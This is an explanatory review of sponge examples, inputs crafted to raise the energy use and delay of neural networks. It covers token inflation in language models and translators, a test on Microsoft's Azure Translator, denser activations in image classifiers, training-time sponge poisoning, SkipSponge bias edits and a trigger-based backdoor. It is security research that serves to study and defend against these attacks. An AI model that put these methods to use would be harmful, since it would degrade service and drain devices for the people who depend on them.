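# Sponge examples: inputs that raise the energy use and delay of neural networks

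## Why inputs of the same size can cost different amounts of energy

A sponge example is an input that an attacker crafts to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. A sponge sentence has the same number of characters as a normal one, and a sponge image has the same number of pixels. The extra energy or time is used inside the network.

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), a preprint by researchers at the University of Cambridge, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, introduced the attack and its name. A heavily revised version (2021), prepared for the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy, reported that language models used roughly 30 times more energy and time on sponge examples than on ordinary text in the worst-affected tasks. Image models used only 1 to 3 percent more energy. The attack also slowed down a commercial translation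 service run by Microsoft.

Security engineers classify attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Until 2020, most research on attacking neural networks dealt with the first two. Membership inference, which reveals whether a given record was in a model's training data, breaches confidentiality. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong classification, breach integrity. Sponge examples attack availability, which is users' ability to get timely service. The model's answer may well be correct, but it arrives too late or the device's battery runs out first.

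*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how denial-of-service attacks on neural networks differ from older attacks on computer networks. A network attacker typically sends a flood of requests, or oversized ones, and operators respond by filtering on rate and size. A sponge example is a well-formed request of normal size that requires extra computation, so it often passes these filters. The most similar older attacks target hash tables and regular expressions, where a short input triggers the slowest path through an algorithm.

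### The energy gap

Shumailov and colleagues use the term "energy gap" for the difference between the average and worst-case energy use of inputs of the same size. They hold the number of characters or pixels constant and keep every value within its normal range. The energy needed for one inference (running a trained network once on an input) then depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses. An attacker can exploit the gap because these counts can differ between inputs of the same size.

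One reason they vary is that language models take a variable number of steps. A translation model of the Transformer type, the design behind most language models, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. It then writes its output one token at a time, with a fresh pass through the network for each, until it produces an end-of-sentence marker. Two sentences of equal length can split into different numbers of tokens and lead to outputs of very different lengths. In the paper's analysis, the cost of the output loop grows with the number of input tokens multiplied by the number of output tokens, and also with the sizes of the numerical vectors that represent them. Doubling both token counts therefore roughly quadruples the work, without a single extra character. (The authors list the vector sizes as something an attacker could manipulate too, but in a trained model these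 are normally fixed.)

The other reason is that some hardware skips zeros. Each unit in a network produces a number called its activation, and many networks compute it with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns every negative value into zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some chips skip the operation, and some also compress the zeros when they move data to and from memory. These chips can skip less work when an input produces a higher activation density, which is the share of activations that are not zero. In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) ran 500 ordinary images through a small image classifier and found that the share of zeros varied by nearly 6 percent and the running time on a zero-skipping accelerator by nearly 10 percent.

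Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energy-Latency Attacks* that an attack on zero-skipping can never make a network use more energy than it would with nothing skipped. The attack also needs hardware that supports skipping, and Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU software generally does not skip arbitrary zeros. Extra steps use more energy on any processor, and they can accumulate until the model reaches its operator's limit on length or time.

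Both features are designed to save energy on average, but they don't reduce energy use in the worst case. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to Spectre, an attack on processors that run instructions speculatively to save time. They use "worst case" more loosely than Gu and colleagues, who reserve the term for a proven maximum. Searching for inputs that use a lot of energy doesn't prove a maximum, so the measured gap between average and worst-case energy use is a lower bound on the real gap.

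### The energy formula

The paper starts from a standard account of what a chip consumes:

E = (static power + dynamic power) × time

dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Static power is the power that circuits leak while idle, and it depends on temperature. Dynamic power is used to switch the circuits, and it depends on activity (the share of circuits that are active), capacitance (a property of the chip) and frequency (the clock speed).

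Someone who can only send inputs can directly change two of these terms, activity and time. Extra steps lengthen the time. Fewer zeros raise the activity, because circuits that would have sat idle now have something to multiply. Inputs affect temperature and frequency only indirectly, through the way the hardware reacts to the load. A hot chip throttles itself by lowering its frequency and voltage. Shumailov and colleagues observed that this raised total energy, because the run took so much longer. Their inputs sometimes pushed a GPU past its throttling temperature and occasionally crashed its drivers, but the study did not cover deliberate overheating.

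Energy is average power multiplied by time, so dividing the increase in energy by the increase in time gives a rough estimate of the increase in average power. Across the paper's language tasks, this estimate ranges from 1.11-fold to 1.66-fold on the GPU. In one English-to-German translation test, energy rose 27.8-fold and time 24.2-fold, so power rose only about 1.15-fold and nearly all of the extra energy came from running longer.

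### Three attackers

The paper considers attackers with three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters. An interactive black-box attacker knows neither, but can query the model without limit and measure how long each answer takes or how much energy it uses. A blind attacker also knows neither and cannot query or measure the model beforehand, so they have to reuse sponge examples found on another model.

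The search for these inputs mostly uses a genetic algorithm. It starts from a pool of random inputs, scores each one, keeps the highest-scoring tenth as parents, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. The white-box version scores an input by estimating how many operations it will cause, and the black-box version uses measured time or energy. For images, the white-box attacker can instead use gradients to increase activations directly.

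None of these objectives requires the input to look natural or the model's answer to stay the same. Later descriptions are sometimes imprecise about this. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on spiking neural networks, describes the original sponge examples as preserving the predicted class. That is a condition of the attack by Krithivasan and colleagues, who also limited the change to each image so that it would be hard to see. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues remark that the original sponge images looked artificial. A person would probably notice them, but nobody looks at the inputs to an automated service.

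All three attackers work under the same favorable conditions. The target processes one input at a time on a single processor, with no limit on the rate of requests and only the hardware's own power and heat controls to restrain it. But the attacker has no physical access and cannot reprogram or reconfigure the machine. Shumailov and colleagues call the one-at-a-time setting a starting point, and it leaves open what happens on a server that processes many users' requests together. The lack of a rate limit mostly helps the attacker search for sponge examples, since a pool of 1,000 candidates over 100 rounds, one of the paper's settings, takes about 100,000 measurements. Once the attacker has a good sponge example, a rate limit helps the defender much less, because each permitted request still uses a lot of energy or time.

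### Test platforms

"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" measured energy on two real processors and estimated it for a simulated third. The first was an Intel Xeon E5-2620 v4, a server CPU, read through Intel's built-in energy counters. The second was an NVIDIA GeForce 1080 Ti, a graphics card with a 250-watt power limit that starts to throttle at 84°C. The third, simulated by a program written for the paper, was an ASIC, a chip designed for one kind of job, in this case running neural networks with zero-skipping.

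The simulator counts operations and accesses to main memory, then multiplies each count by a fixed energy value taken from published measurements of an older generation of chips. Fetching a 32-bit value from memory uses 1,950 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about 527 times the 3.7 picojoules used by a floating-point multiplication. The simulator's totals therefore depend heavily on how often it counts data as coming from main memory. The authors adopted what they call a conservative memory flushing strategy for this.

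The simulator gives the same result every time, but it can't provide a usable estimate of latency. Measurements on real machines vary much more. In some black-box experiments, Shumailov and colleagues found that energy and latency differed by up to ten times between two servers with similar configurations.

### From "10 to 200" to 30

The 2020 abstract says energy use increases by a factor of 10 to 200, while the 2021 abstract gives a factor of about 30 for language models. The preprint's public listing still shows the 2020 abstract, so readers who check only the listing will see the superseded range.

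The top of that range came from the simulator. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Shumailov and colleagues estimated that processing ordinary text used 47.34 millijoules and the best sponge examples used 9,345.28 millijoules, 197 times as much. Measured GPU time on the same task rose by a factor of 36.

The simulated baselines changed a lot between versions. The figures below are for RoBERTa, a language model, on two other tasks, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

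| Task and input size | Version | Ordinary text (mJ) | Sponge (mJ) | Added energy (mJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 15 | 2020 | 4.30 | 87.11 | 82.81 | 20.3 |
| CoLA, 15 | 2021 | 504.93 | 583.56 | 78.63 | 1.16 |
| CoLA, 50 | 2020 | 4.30 | 275.27 | 270.97 | 64.0 |
| CoLA, 50 | 2021 | 511.43 | 780.57 | 269.14 | 1.53 |
| MNLI, 15 | 2020 | 12.88 | 89.96 | 77.08 | 6.98 |
| MNLI, 15 | 2021 | 509.19 | 586.43 | 77.24 | 1.15 |

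The energy that a sponge example adds hardly changed between the 2020 and 2021 versions. Ordinary and sponge inputs both gained about 500 millijoules, which looks like a fixed amount of energy per inference that the 2020 version left out. Including it in the baseline reduces a twentyfold increase to 16 percent. A weaker search cannot explain the drop, because the 2021 search used ten times as many rounds and a pool ten times as large. The 2020 baseline for CoLA is also 4.30 millijoules at every input size from 15 to 100, which suggests that it was not matched to the size of the attack input, as the energy gap requires. The 2020 figures illustrate Gu and colleagues' general warning that a large ratio may only reflect a tiny baseline, so the 2021 figures are the ones to use.

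### The claim to be first

The 2021 version also added the claim that sponge examples are, "to our knowledge", the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning components of such systems. By then, there were other candidates for the first such attack.

*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) attacked adaptive networks, which save energy by switching off parts of themselves when an input does not need them. Its altered images could force such a network to do up to all of the computation it would otherwise have skipped. The paper presented this as the first attack on the energy consumption of an adaptive network, and its project page, *ilfo project*, extends the claim to deep neural networks in general. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2020, so reviewers had accepted it before the sponge preprint came out.

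Krithivasan and colleagues also have a strong claim to priority. Their journal received the manuscript on 18 April 2020, seven weeks before the sponge preprint appeared, although the manuscript became public only after the preprint. Their attack removes zeros from a network's activations, and it raised running time on a zero-skipping accelerator by a factor of 1.12 to 1.59. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues present this work as a later improvement on sponge examples, but the dates rule that out. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) credits the sponge paper with the first attacks on systems that exploit zeros, which is correct by publication date but not by submission date. Krithivasan's group and the sponge group most likely arrived at the idea independently.

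DeepSloth is weaker evidence against the claim. Hong, Kaya and colleagues presented this attack in *A Panda?*, posted in October 2020, four months after the sponge preprint. It slows down multi-exit networks, which stop computing early once their confidence in an answer is high enough. *A Panda?* compares the attack to denial of service, but claims priority only for that type of network and cites ILFO as earlier work.

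The claim is therefore too broad if raising a network's energy use counts as denial of service, as it does in the sponge paper. A narrower claim still holds, because ILFO, DeepSloth and the attack by Krithivasan and colleagues all targeted image classifiers, and none of them searched for inputs that raise energy use or delay simply by timing the victim's replies. The sponge paper did search this way, and it also attacked language models, where its effects were largest.

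## Language models: making text expensive to process

Text gives an attacker much more scope than images do to increase computation, because even a short text can require a lot of it. Shumailov and colleagues attacked translation models that split a sentence into tokens and convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The models then generate the output one token at a time, and each step depends on the whole input and everything generated so far. An attacker can therefore try to increase the number of both input and output tokens.

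### From characters to tokens

A tokeniser uses a dictionary of common words and word fragments, since a dictionary of every word would make the model too complex. A common word usually becomes a single token, while an unknown word is split into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a rare 16-character word for the fear of being forgotten, which becomes four tokens ("ath", "az", "agor" and "aphobia"). Misspelling it as "Athazagoraphpbia" raises the count to seven, because "aphpbia" splits into "aph", "p", "bi" and "a". A 16-character string that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens, one per character.

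In a hypothetical translation model, the work is proportional to the number of input tokens times the number of output tokens. A 16-character phrase with 4 input tokens and a 5-token translation needs 4 × 5 = 20 units of work. If a typing error raises the counts to 7 and 8, the phrase needs 56 units, nearly three times as much. An attack string with 16 input tokens and a 100-token output needs 1,600 units, 80 times the original amount.

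For short texts, the input affects actual energy use and delay less than this example suggests. Much of the work in each pass comes from the model's parameters and is about the same whether the input has 4 tokens or 16. Output length matters more because it sets the number of passes.

In their conference slides, Shumailov and colleagues call this repeated generation an "unbounded loop". In practice, most software sets a maximum output length in case the end-of-sentence token never comes. Gu and colleagues describe a later attack, NMTSloth, that tries to reach this maximum with the smallest possible changes to an ordinary sentence, so the input can still look normal. On three public translation systems, changing a single character or token increased GPU latency by 76 to 1,953 percent, making the longest delay about 20 times the normal one.

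### The genetic algorithm

The gradient method for images doesn't work for text, because characters can't be changed by small amounts. The genetic algorithm avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each candidate input.

The algorithm recombines two high-scoring texts by joining the left part of one to the right part of the other, then changing some of the result at random. In the paper's illustration, "availability" and "exploitation" combine into "availtation", which a random change turns into "availnation".

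Shumailov and colleagues ran the black-box search on an English-to-French translator twice, once with response time as the score and once with energy. Both searches found inputs that took more resources to process. Energy was the steadier score, because response time varied with the state of the hardware. But the search guided by time also found inputs that used more energy on the simulated chip, which matters because a remote attacker can usually measure only time.

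The algorithm quickly exploited the weakness in the tokeniser by inserting backslashes into words, which broke them into more tokens. Where the halves of two parents were joined, two ordinary characters sometimes ended up side by side, which wasted a chance to add a token. The researchers made the algorithm swap the two halves at random, which helped slightly. They also point out that an attacker who knew the dictionary could design the worst token sequences without a search.

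Finding sponge examples did not take a very large search. For almost all input lengths, results levelled off within 100 rounds, and going beyond 1,000 rounds added little. Larger pools also helped only slightly, and they could heat the GPU enough to slow it down.

### Measured increases

The main experiments used the white-box search, with 1,000 candidates and 1,000 rounds. They covered RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks and several translation models from FairSeq, an open-source toolkit. The table gives GPU results as multiples of those for ordinary text.

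| Task | Input size | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.30 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
| English–French, 2014 | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| English–German, 2016 | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
| English–German, 2018 | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
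| English–Russian, 2019 | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

The paper's body text gives maximum increases of 26-fold for energy and 30-fold for latency, but appears to swap the two figures. The conference slides give 30-fold for energy and 27-fold for time, consistent with the table.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the increases to longer token sequences in both the model's input and its output. That explanation fits translation well, but RoBERTa doesn't generate an output sentence in any of its three tasks. On CoLA and MNLI, where only the input can grow, energy use roughly doubled. The 26.64-fold increase on WSC, the Winograd Schema Challenge, is harder to explain. In the 2020 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues guessed that differences between tasks came from the details of each task and the richness of the dictionaries, but didn't test this.

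Random text also takes a lot of energy to process, because random characters rarely form words that the tokeniser knows and so are split into many tokens. On CoLA and MNLI, sponge examples used only about 11 percent more energy than random text, so the search added little. "Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" compares an attack with random text to barrage jamming, which drowns out a receiver with noise. On the 2016 English–German model, however, sponge examples used 18 times as much energy as random text, probably because random text produces many input tokens but seldom keeps the model generating output. The search was most useful for finding the unusual inputs that do.

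The published table mistakenly gives GPU time in milliseconds instead of seconds. It lists 0.09 for an ordinary English–German translation that used 8,574 millijoules. Using that much energy in 0.09 milliseconds would require about 95 kilowatts, roughly 380 times the card's 250-watt limit. If the time is in seconds, the power is a plausible 95 watts. The paper's other translation times are similar in size and are given in seconds. An ordinary translation therefore took about a tenth of a second and a sponge example about two seconds.

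### A likely limit on output length

Several of the energy figures suggest that the most energy-intensive translations stopped only because they reached a maximum length. This is an inference, because the paper does not report output lengths for these tests.

On the simulated chip, ordinary English–German text used 1,572 millijoules (standard deviation 302), while sponge examples used 48,446 millijoules (standard deviation 0.06). Sponge energy also barely varied on the 2018 English–German and 2019 English–Russian models, and was within 3 percent of that figure. It should have varied much more if the models had ended their translations at different points. English–French sponge examples, which were far less effective, had a standard deviation of 166 millijoules.

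A small spread alone would be weak evidence of a limit on energy use, since a genetic algorithm can end with a pool of near-identical texts. But the paper also reports a separate search on the 2016 English–German model, with 100 rounds instead of 1,000. Its sponge examples used 48,447 millijoules, which differs from the longer search's result by less than 0.002%. Results this close are unlikely unless both searches reached that limit.

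FairSeq limits the length of its output. In a copy of its text generator, *HuBERT / fairseq /sequence_generator.py*, the default maximum is 200 tokens, whatever the length of the input. Shumailov and colleagues may have used a different setting. If they used the default and each token took about the same time, the 24-fold increase for English–German would mean that ordinary translations had about eight tokens, which is plausible for such short inputs.

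The amplification factor of about 30 would then depend heavily on the software's output limit. A limit of 400 tokens could roughly double the factor, and a limit of 50 would remove most of it. Longer ordinary sentences would also reduce the factor, because their translations would already come closer to the limit.

### Transfer to unfamiliar models

To test the blind attack, Shumailov and colleagues ran inputs optimised for the 2016 English–German model on the French, Russian and 2018 German translators. Across the CPU, the GPU and the simulated chip, the inputs raised energy or time by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3 on these translators, compared with 26 to 43 on the 2016 model.

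Random text did about as well. The comparison below is for GPU energy, again relative to ordinary text.

| Target model | Transferred sponge examples | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, 2014 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| English–German, 2018 | 1.75 | 1.36 |
| English–Russian, 2019 | 2.68 | 2.76 |

The two columns come from different experiments with different baselines. Processing ordinary English–French text took 6,147 millijoules in the transfer test and 9,492 in the main one, probably because the authors reran the main experiments for the 2021 version but kept the transfer results from 2020. In absolute terms, random text took more energy to process than the transferred inputs on the French and Russian models, and less on the German one.

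In these results, sponge examples still increased the processing load on an unfamiliar translator, but they had no clear advantage over random characters. The transferred inputs probably still split into many tokens, while the long outputs were specific to the original model. A blind attacker could therefore get most of the measured effect by sending random characters instead of searching for sponge examples.

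### The Microsoft Azure Translator test

The 2021 version added a test on Microsoft's Azure Translator, a commercial service. Shumailov and colleagues knew nothing about its model, training data or hardware, so they used the black-box search with response time as the score. Each input had 50 characters, and each run used a pool of 500 candidates over 50 rounds. They did four runs in sequence, sending one text at a time from a server on the same continent.

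All four runs found inputs that took several seconds to translate. The paper reports a rise from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some of the 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long, which is strong evidence that the search had found the same weakness as in the laboratory. Azure gave its translations of the sponge examples confidence scores above 0.9, so checking for low scores would not have caught them.

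Response times fluctuated during the runs in a way the authors had not seen on their own machines. They suspected that Azure was caching its answers, so that repeated text got a stored translation almost at once. An input that had been slow would then suddenly score badly, and the search would have to find a new one. The authors could not confirm this because they had no information about Azure's caching.

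The four runs account for about 100,000 queries (500 × 50 × 4), and the authors put the total, including testing, at around 200,000. They paid for the service and sent only valid requests. To limit the load, they used only 50 of the 10,000 permitted characters, avoided sending sponge examples in parallel, and worked at night in the data centre's time zone. They told Microsoft about the vulnerability and shared a draft of the paper. They and Microsoft then added sponge examples to a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

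### The 6,000-fold figure

The 6-second response is plausible, but the 1-millisecond baseline is doubtful. In the transfer experiment, an ordinary English–German translation took about 56 milliseconds on the researchers' GPU. Microsoft may well have had faster hardware, but a 56-fold advantage on a single short request would be surprising. The paper also gives the baseline as a time measured at the requesting server, which includes the round trip across the network. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the data centre would have had to be within 100 kilometres even if the translation itself took no time.

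Microsoft's own figures are much higher. In the current Translator documentation, *service limits* gives a typical response time of 150 to 300 milliseconds for texts of up to 100 characters. A reply to Martin's question on Microsoft's support forum, *Timeout limitation in Azure Cognitive Services* (2020), gave the same range in August 2020. That was between the two versions of the sponge paper, so the range probably applied around the time of the test.

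With a baseline of 150 to 300 milliseconds, a 6-second response takes 20 to 40 times as long as normal, close to the 23- to 26-fold increases measured in the laboratory on the most vulnerable translation models. The forum reply also gives a maximum latency of 13 seconds, after which the service returned a timeout. An input that reached this limit would have taken at most about 87 times as long as a typical short request.

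Caching might explain the low baseline. If Azure had already translated the ordinary sentences used for the baseline, the measured times may be for retrieving stored answers instead of producing new translations. The paper doesn't give enough detail about the baseline to settle this. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, published in July 2026, still repeats the figure, describing a rise from about 1 millisecond to several seconds.

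The authors also suggest that Azure's energy use rose by a factor in the thousands, but they could not measure it. They extrapolated from their own GPU, where energy and time rose by similar factors when it processed one text at a time. On a shared commercial server, some of the 6 seconds may have been spent waiting. The same extrapolation from Microsoft's typical response times gives an energy increase by a factor in the tens.

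## Image models: removing the zeros that hardware skips

An image classifier does almost the same amount of work on every picture, because software crops or scales each one to a standard size and the network runs it through the same layers once. An attacker can't add tokens or extra passes, as they can with text. Shumailov and colleagues therefore targeted the number of activations that are zero, the only thing that still varies.

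### How much a chip saves by skipping zeros

Suppose four units in one layer compute −2, 3, −1 and 0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the next layer receives 0, 3, 0 and 0.5. Each unit in that layer multiplies these four numbers by its weights and adds the results. An ordinary chip does four multiplications per unit, while a zero-skipping chip does two. If an attacker alters the image so that the first four units compute 0.1, 3, 0.2 and 0.5, the activation density rises from 50 to 100 percent and the zero-skipping chip has to do all four multiplications.

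The possible increase is much smaller in real classifiers. Shumailov and colleagues simulated seven of them on a chip that skips zeros and compresses memory traffic, and on a chip that does neither. With ordinary photographs, ResNet-18 used 87.1 percent as much energy on the first chip as on the second. An attack that removed all of the savings would therefore raise its energy use by only about 15 percent (1 ÷ 0.871 = 1.148). The same calculation gives 41 percent for DenseNet-161, the highest of the seven. Even these maximum increases are far smaller than the 30-fold increases in translation.

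*Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on defending object detectors, attributes the weak effect to most activations already being non-zero for most images. The simulations support this explanation, since 75 to 87 percent of all activations were non-zero on ordinary photographs, although the share directly after ReLU was only 40 to 65 percent.

Networks without ReLU may have no energy savings for an attack to remove. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of turning them into zeros. Simulated energy use then approached the maximum even on ordinary images.

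### Searching for dense images

The white-box attacker adjusts the pixels with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients, to minimise

−Σₗ ‖aₗ‖₂

Here aₗ is the list of activations in layer l, and ‖aₗ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression makes the activations larger.

This is only a proxy for energy use, because the energy a zero-skipping chip saves depends on how many activations are zero, not on how large the others are. The activations (3, 0, 0, 4) score 5 and require two multiplications, while (1, 1, 1, 1) score only 2 but require four. The search would therefore select the first list, even though it takes half as much work.

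The genetic algorithm needed several changes for images. It combined two parent images by taking each pixel at random from one or the other. Shumailov and colleagues found that adding noise to every pixel erased the features that gave the parents dense activations, so they changed only 1 percent of the pixels. They also kept images from at least 20 classes in the pool, because density depended on the class. Rotating, transposing and rescaling images didn't help much.

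### Simulated results

The table shows how simulated energy use changed relative to that for ordinary photographs. The last column shows what the increase would be if the chip saved no energy.

| Network | Photographs (mJ) | Gradient search | Genetic search | Random noise | No savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | +3.1% | +0.1% | −4.0% | +14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 | +2.6% | +0.2% | −3.0% | +18.8% |
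| ResNet-101 | 253.0 | +2.2% | +0.5% | −1.6% | +19.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 | +3.6% | +1.6% | −2.0% | +32.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 282.3 | +2.2% | +1.7% | −1.1% | +40.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 | +1.2% | +2.1% | −0.5% | +33.9% |
| MobileNet v2 | 85.1 | +2.9% | −0.7% | −5.0% | +21.8% |

The gradient search raised ResNet-18's energy use from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules and DenseNet-121's from 147.2 to 152.6. The genetic search did worse on six of the seven networks, and on MobileNet its images took less energy to process than ordinary photographs. One likely reason is that it started from random images. Unlike random text, random images take less energy to process than ordinary ones, so the search first had to make up that difference.

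The last column overstates what an attacker could achieve on some networks, because certain activations are zero for every possible image. Shumailov and colleagues identified these by calculating the range of values each activation could take. On DenseNet-121, at most 82.9 percent of activations can be non-zero, and the gradient search reached 82.6 percent, so a better search could hardly increase energy use further. On ResNet-18, the search raised density only about a quarter of the way from the level for ordinary photographs to the calculated limit.

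Some kinds of photograph also consistently produce denser activations than others. On ResNet-18, the densest classes were "greenhouse" and "howler monkey", and the sparsest were "wing" and "spotlight". Similar classes were dense on other networks, so an attacker could send ordinary photographs from those classes without running a search, but would gain little because the energy used to process natural images had a standard deviation of 1 percent or less on every network.

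### Measurements on real hardware

Shumailov and colleagues also tried to detect the effect on physical processors. They ran MobileNet on a CPU with natural, random and sponge images in shuffled order, after about 30,000 warm-up images to let the temperature settle. They compared the energy readings with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank higher than those in another. The three groups differed significantly, and processing sponge images took 1.5 percent more energy. Detecting the difference took about 100 readings per group at a stable temperature and about 300 otherwise.

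The baseline for the 1.5 percent figure is unclear. In the same sentence, the authors report an increase of more than 7 percent for the simulated chip, but their main results for MobileNet show an increase of 2.9 percent over natural images and 8.3 percent over random noise. They may therefore have used noise as the baseline for both figures, and the increase over photographs on the CPU could then be smaller than 1.5 percent. Even at 1.5 percent, a battery that lasts ten hours on ordinary images would last about nine hours and 51 minutes on sponge images, assuming that all its energy goes to the classifier.

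There is no comparable result for GPUs. In the paper's summary of the image experiments, the authors claim that GPU energy readings differed statistically between natural and sponge images, and they refer to the appendix for the evidence. But in the appendix, they write that they could not evaluate the GPU readings, which had a standard deviation of over 15 percent. They may have confused the GPU with the CPU in the summary. No GPU measurements therefore support the simulated increases of 1 to 4 percent, and only one small CPU result points in the same direction.

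### Why flat images are dense

The original paper did not explain what makes an image dense. Andreas Müller and Erwin Quiring studied this in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*. They noticed that sponge images and the densest natural photographs had large areas of uniform colour.

Their explanation starts with convolution, in which a network compares small patches of the image with patterns it has learned. A flat area matches few patterns, so the results cluster close to zero. The next step, batch normalisation, shifts and rescales these results using values fixed during training. A result x becomes positive, and so survives ReLU, if it exceeds the threshold

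θ = μ − β√(v + ε) / γ

where μ and v are the mean and variance recorded during training, β and γ are a learned shift and scale, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (This assumes that γ is positive.) Müller and Quiring found that the threshold is more often negative than positive in common networks. If it is −0.1, for example, results between −0.05 and 0.05 all survive. If a detailed image gives results spread evenly from −2 to 2, ReLU turns nearly half of them into zeros.

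This led to two much faster attacks. One picks the densest photographs from an existing collection, and the other generates almost uniform images with slight random noise. On ResNet-18, the density after ReLU was 0.592 for average photographs, 0.672 for the gradient search, 0.680 for the selected photographs and 0.710 for the generated images. The generated images beat both original searches on three of the seven networks and came close on the rest. The original searches took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, while selecting a photograph took less than eight seconds and generating an image took almost no time.

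Müller and Quiring measured density but not energy. In the original ResNet-18 simulations, an extra 0.1 of density after ReLU added about 1.8 millijoules. At that rate, their best images would use about 4 percent more energy than photographs. The new attacks make sponge images much easier to produce, but the images do hardly any more damage than before.

Their explanation doesn't fit all the original findings. Photographs of aircraft wings and spotlights often have large areas of plain sky or darkness, yet Shumailov and colleagues found that these classes were the sparsest. The two studies measured density differently, which may explain part of the mismatch.

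Müller and Quiring repeated the original attacks and reached similar densities, and their version of the genetic search did better than the original on all seven networks. But Gu and colleagues report that the SkipSponge study could not reproduce the original results on images.

### Changing the model instead of the image

An image affects density mainly in the first few layers, but an attacker who can change the network itself can raise density throughout. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who interferes with training, for example because the victim has outsourced it. The resulting model uses more energy on every ordinary input, so the attacker doesn't need to send any sponge examples.

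During a small share of the training updates, the attacker minimises

prediction error − λE

where E estimates the number of non-zero activations and λ sets how much weight it gets. Each activation φ adds φ² / (φ² + σ) to E. If σ is 0.0001, an activation of 1 counts as almost 1, an activation of 0.01 counts as 0.5, and a zero counts as 0. This formula approximates a count but changes smoothly, so training can use its gradient.

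Cinà and colleagues first tried the objective from the original sponge attack, which rewards large activations. It mostly failed to raise energy use, which ranged from 25 percent below that of a normally trained model to 1 percent above it. One model's accuracy also fell from 77 to 19 percent. This confirms that the objective is a poor proxy for energy use when the attacker changes the model, though it worked modestly when the attacker changed only the image.

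The new objective did much better. The researchers trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on three datasets of small object photographs, German traffic signs and celebrity faces. At the stronger settings, simulated energy use rose by 22 to 57 percent, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points. VGG16 on faces had the largest increase, from 63 to 98 percent of the energy it would use without zero-skipping, which removed nearly all of the savings. Interfering with 15 percent of the updates instead of 5 percent made little difference.

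These increases are far larger than those from sponge images, but the attacker needs much more access. The results also come from the simulator written for the original sponge paper, so they don't show how much more energy a physical chip would use.

SkipSponge needs less control because it modifies a model after training. It raises biases, the constants that units add to their results before ReLU, so that some negative results become positive and ReLU outputs fewer zeros. It raises them step by step and undoes a change if accuracy drops too far or energy use falls. In tests by te Lintelo and colleagues, the attack needed less than 1 percent of the training data and raised simulated energy use by 1.4 to 13.1 percent, depending on the model and dataset. It also worked on models that generate or reconstruct images.

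Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes the effect harder to notice by raising energy use only when an image contains a trigger the attacker chose. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) adapts sponge poisoning to models that run on users' devices.

### Spiking networks

An attacker can raise energy use more in spiking neural networks than in ordinary image classifiers. Units in a spiking network communicate through brief pulses called spikes, and on specialised chips a unit that does not spike uses almost no energy. Each spike triggers one operation for every connection leading out of the unit, and energy use rises roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

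In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Spyridon Raptis and Haralampos-G. Stratigopoulos attacked three such networks. Two of the networks processed recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness, and the third processed spoken digits. The attacker knew each network's parameters and could add or remove input events.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos first optimised a separate change for each input. They then built one fixed mask for each network, which took about a minute to build and could be applied to every later input.

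| Dataset | Separate change: operations | Same prediction | Fixed mask: operations | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.50× | 99.5% | 1.19× | 91% |
| SHD (spoken digits) | 1.61× | 99.9% | 1.24× | 73% |
| IBM DVS Gesture (hand gestures) | 2.60× | 98.5% | 1.09× | 89% |

The separate changes were effective and hard to notice from the network's answers. However, an attacker would have to run a slow optimisation between the sensor and the network for every input, which Raptis and Stratigopoulos consider unrealistic on a device that processes a continuous stream. They see the fixed mask as the more realistic threat, because compromised sensor software or a fixed light in the camera's view could introduce it. But the mask is easier to notice, since it reduced accuracy on spoken digits from 76 to 66 percent.

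Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy use by multiplying the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, a published value for Intel's Loihi chip. Gu and colleagues note that this estimate leaves out static power and the energy needed to update each unit's internal state. Both would add to energy use with or without the attack, so the percentage increase on a real chip would probably be smaller.

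### Object detectors

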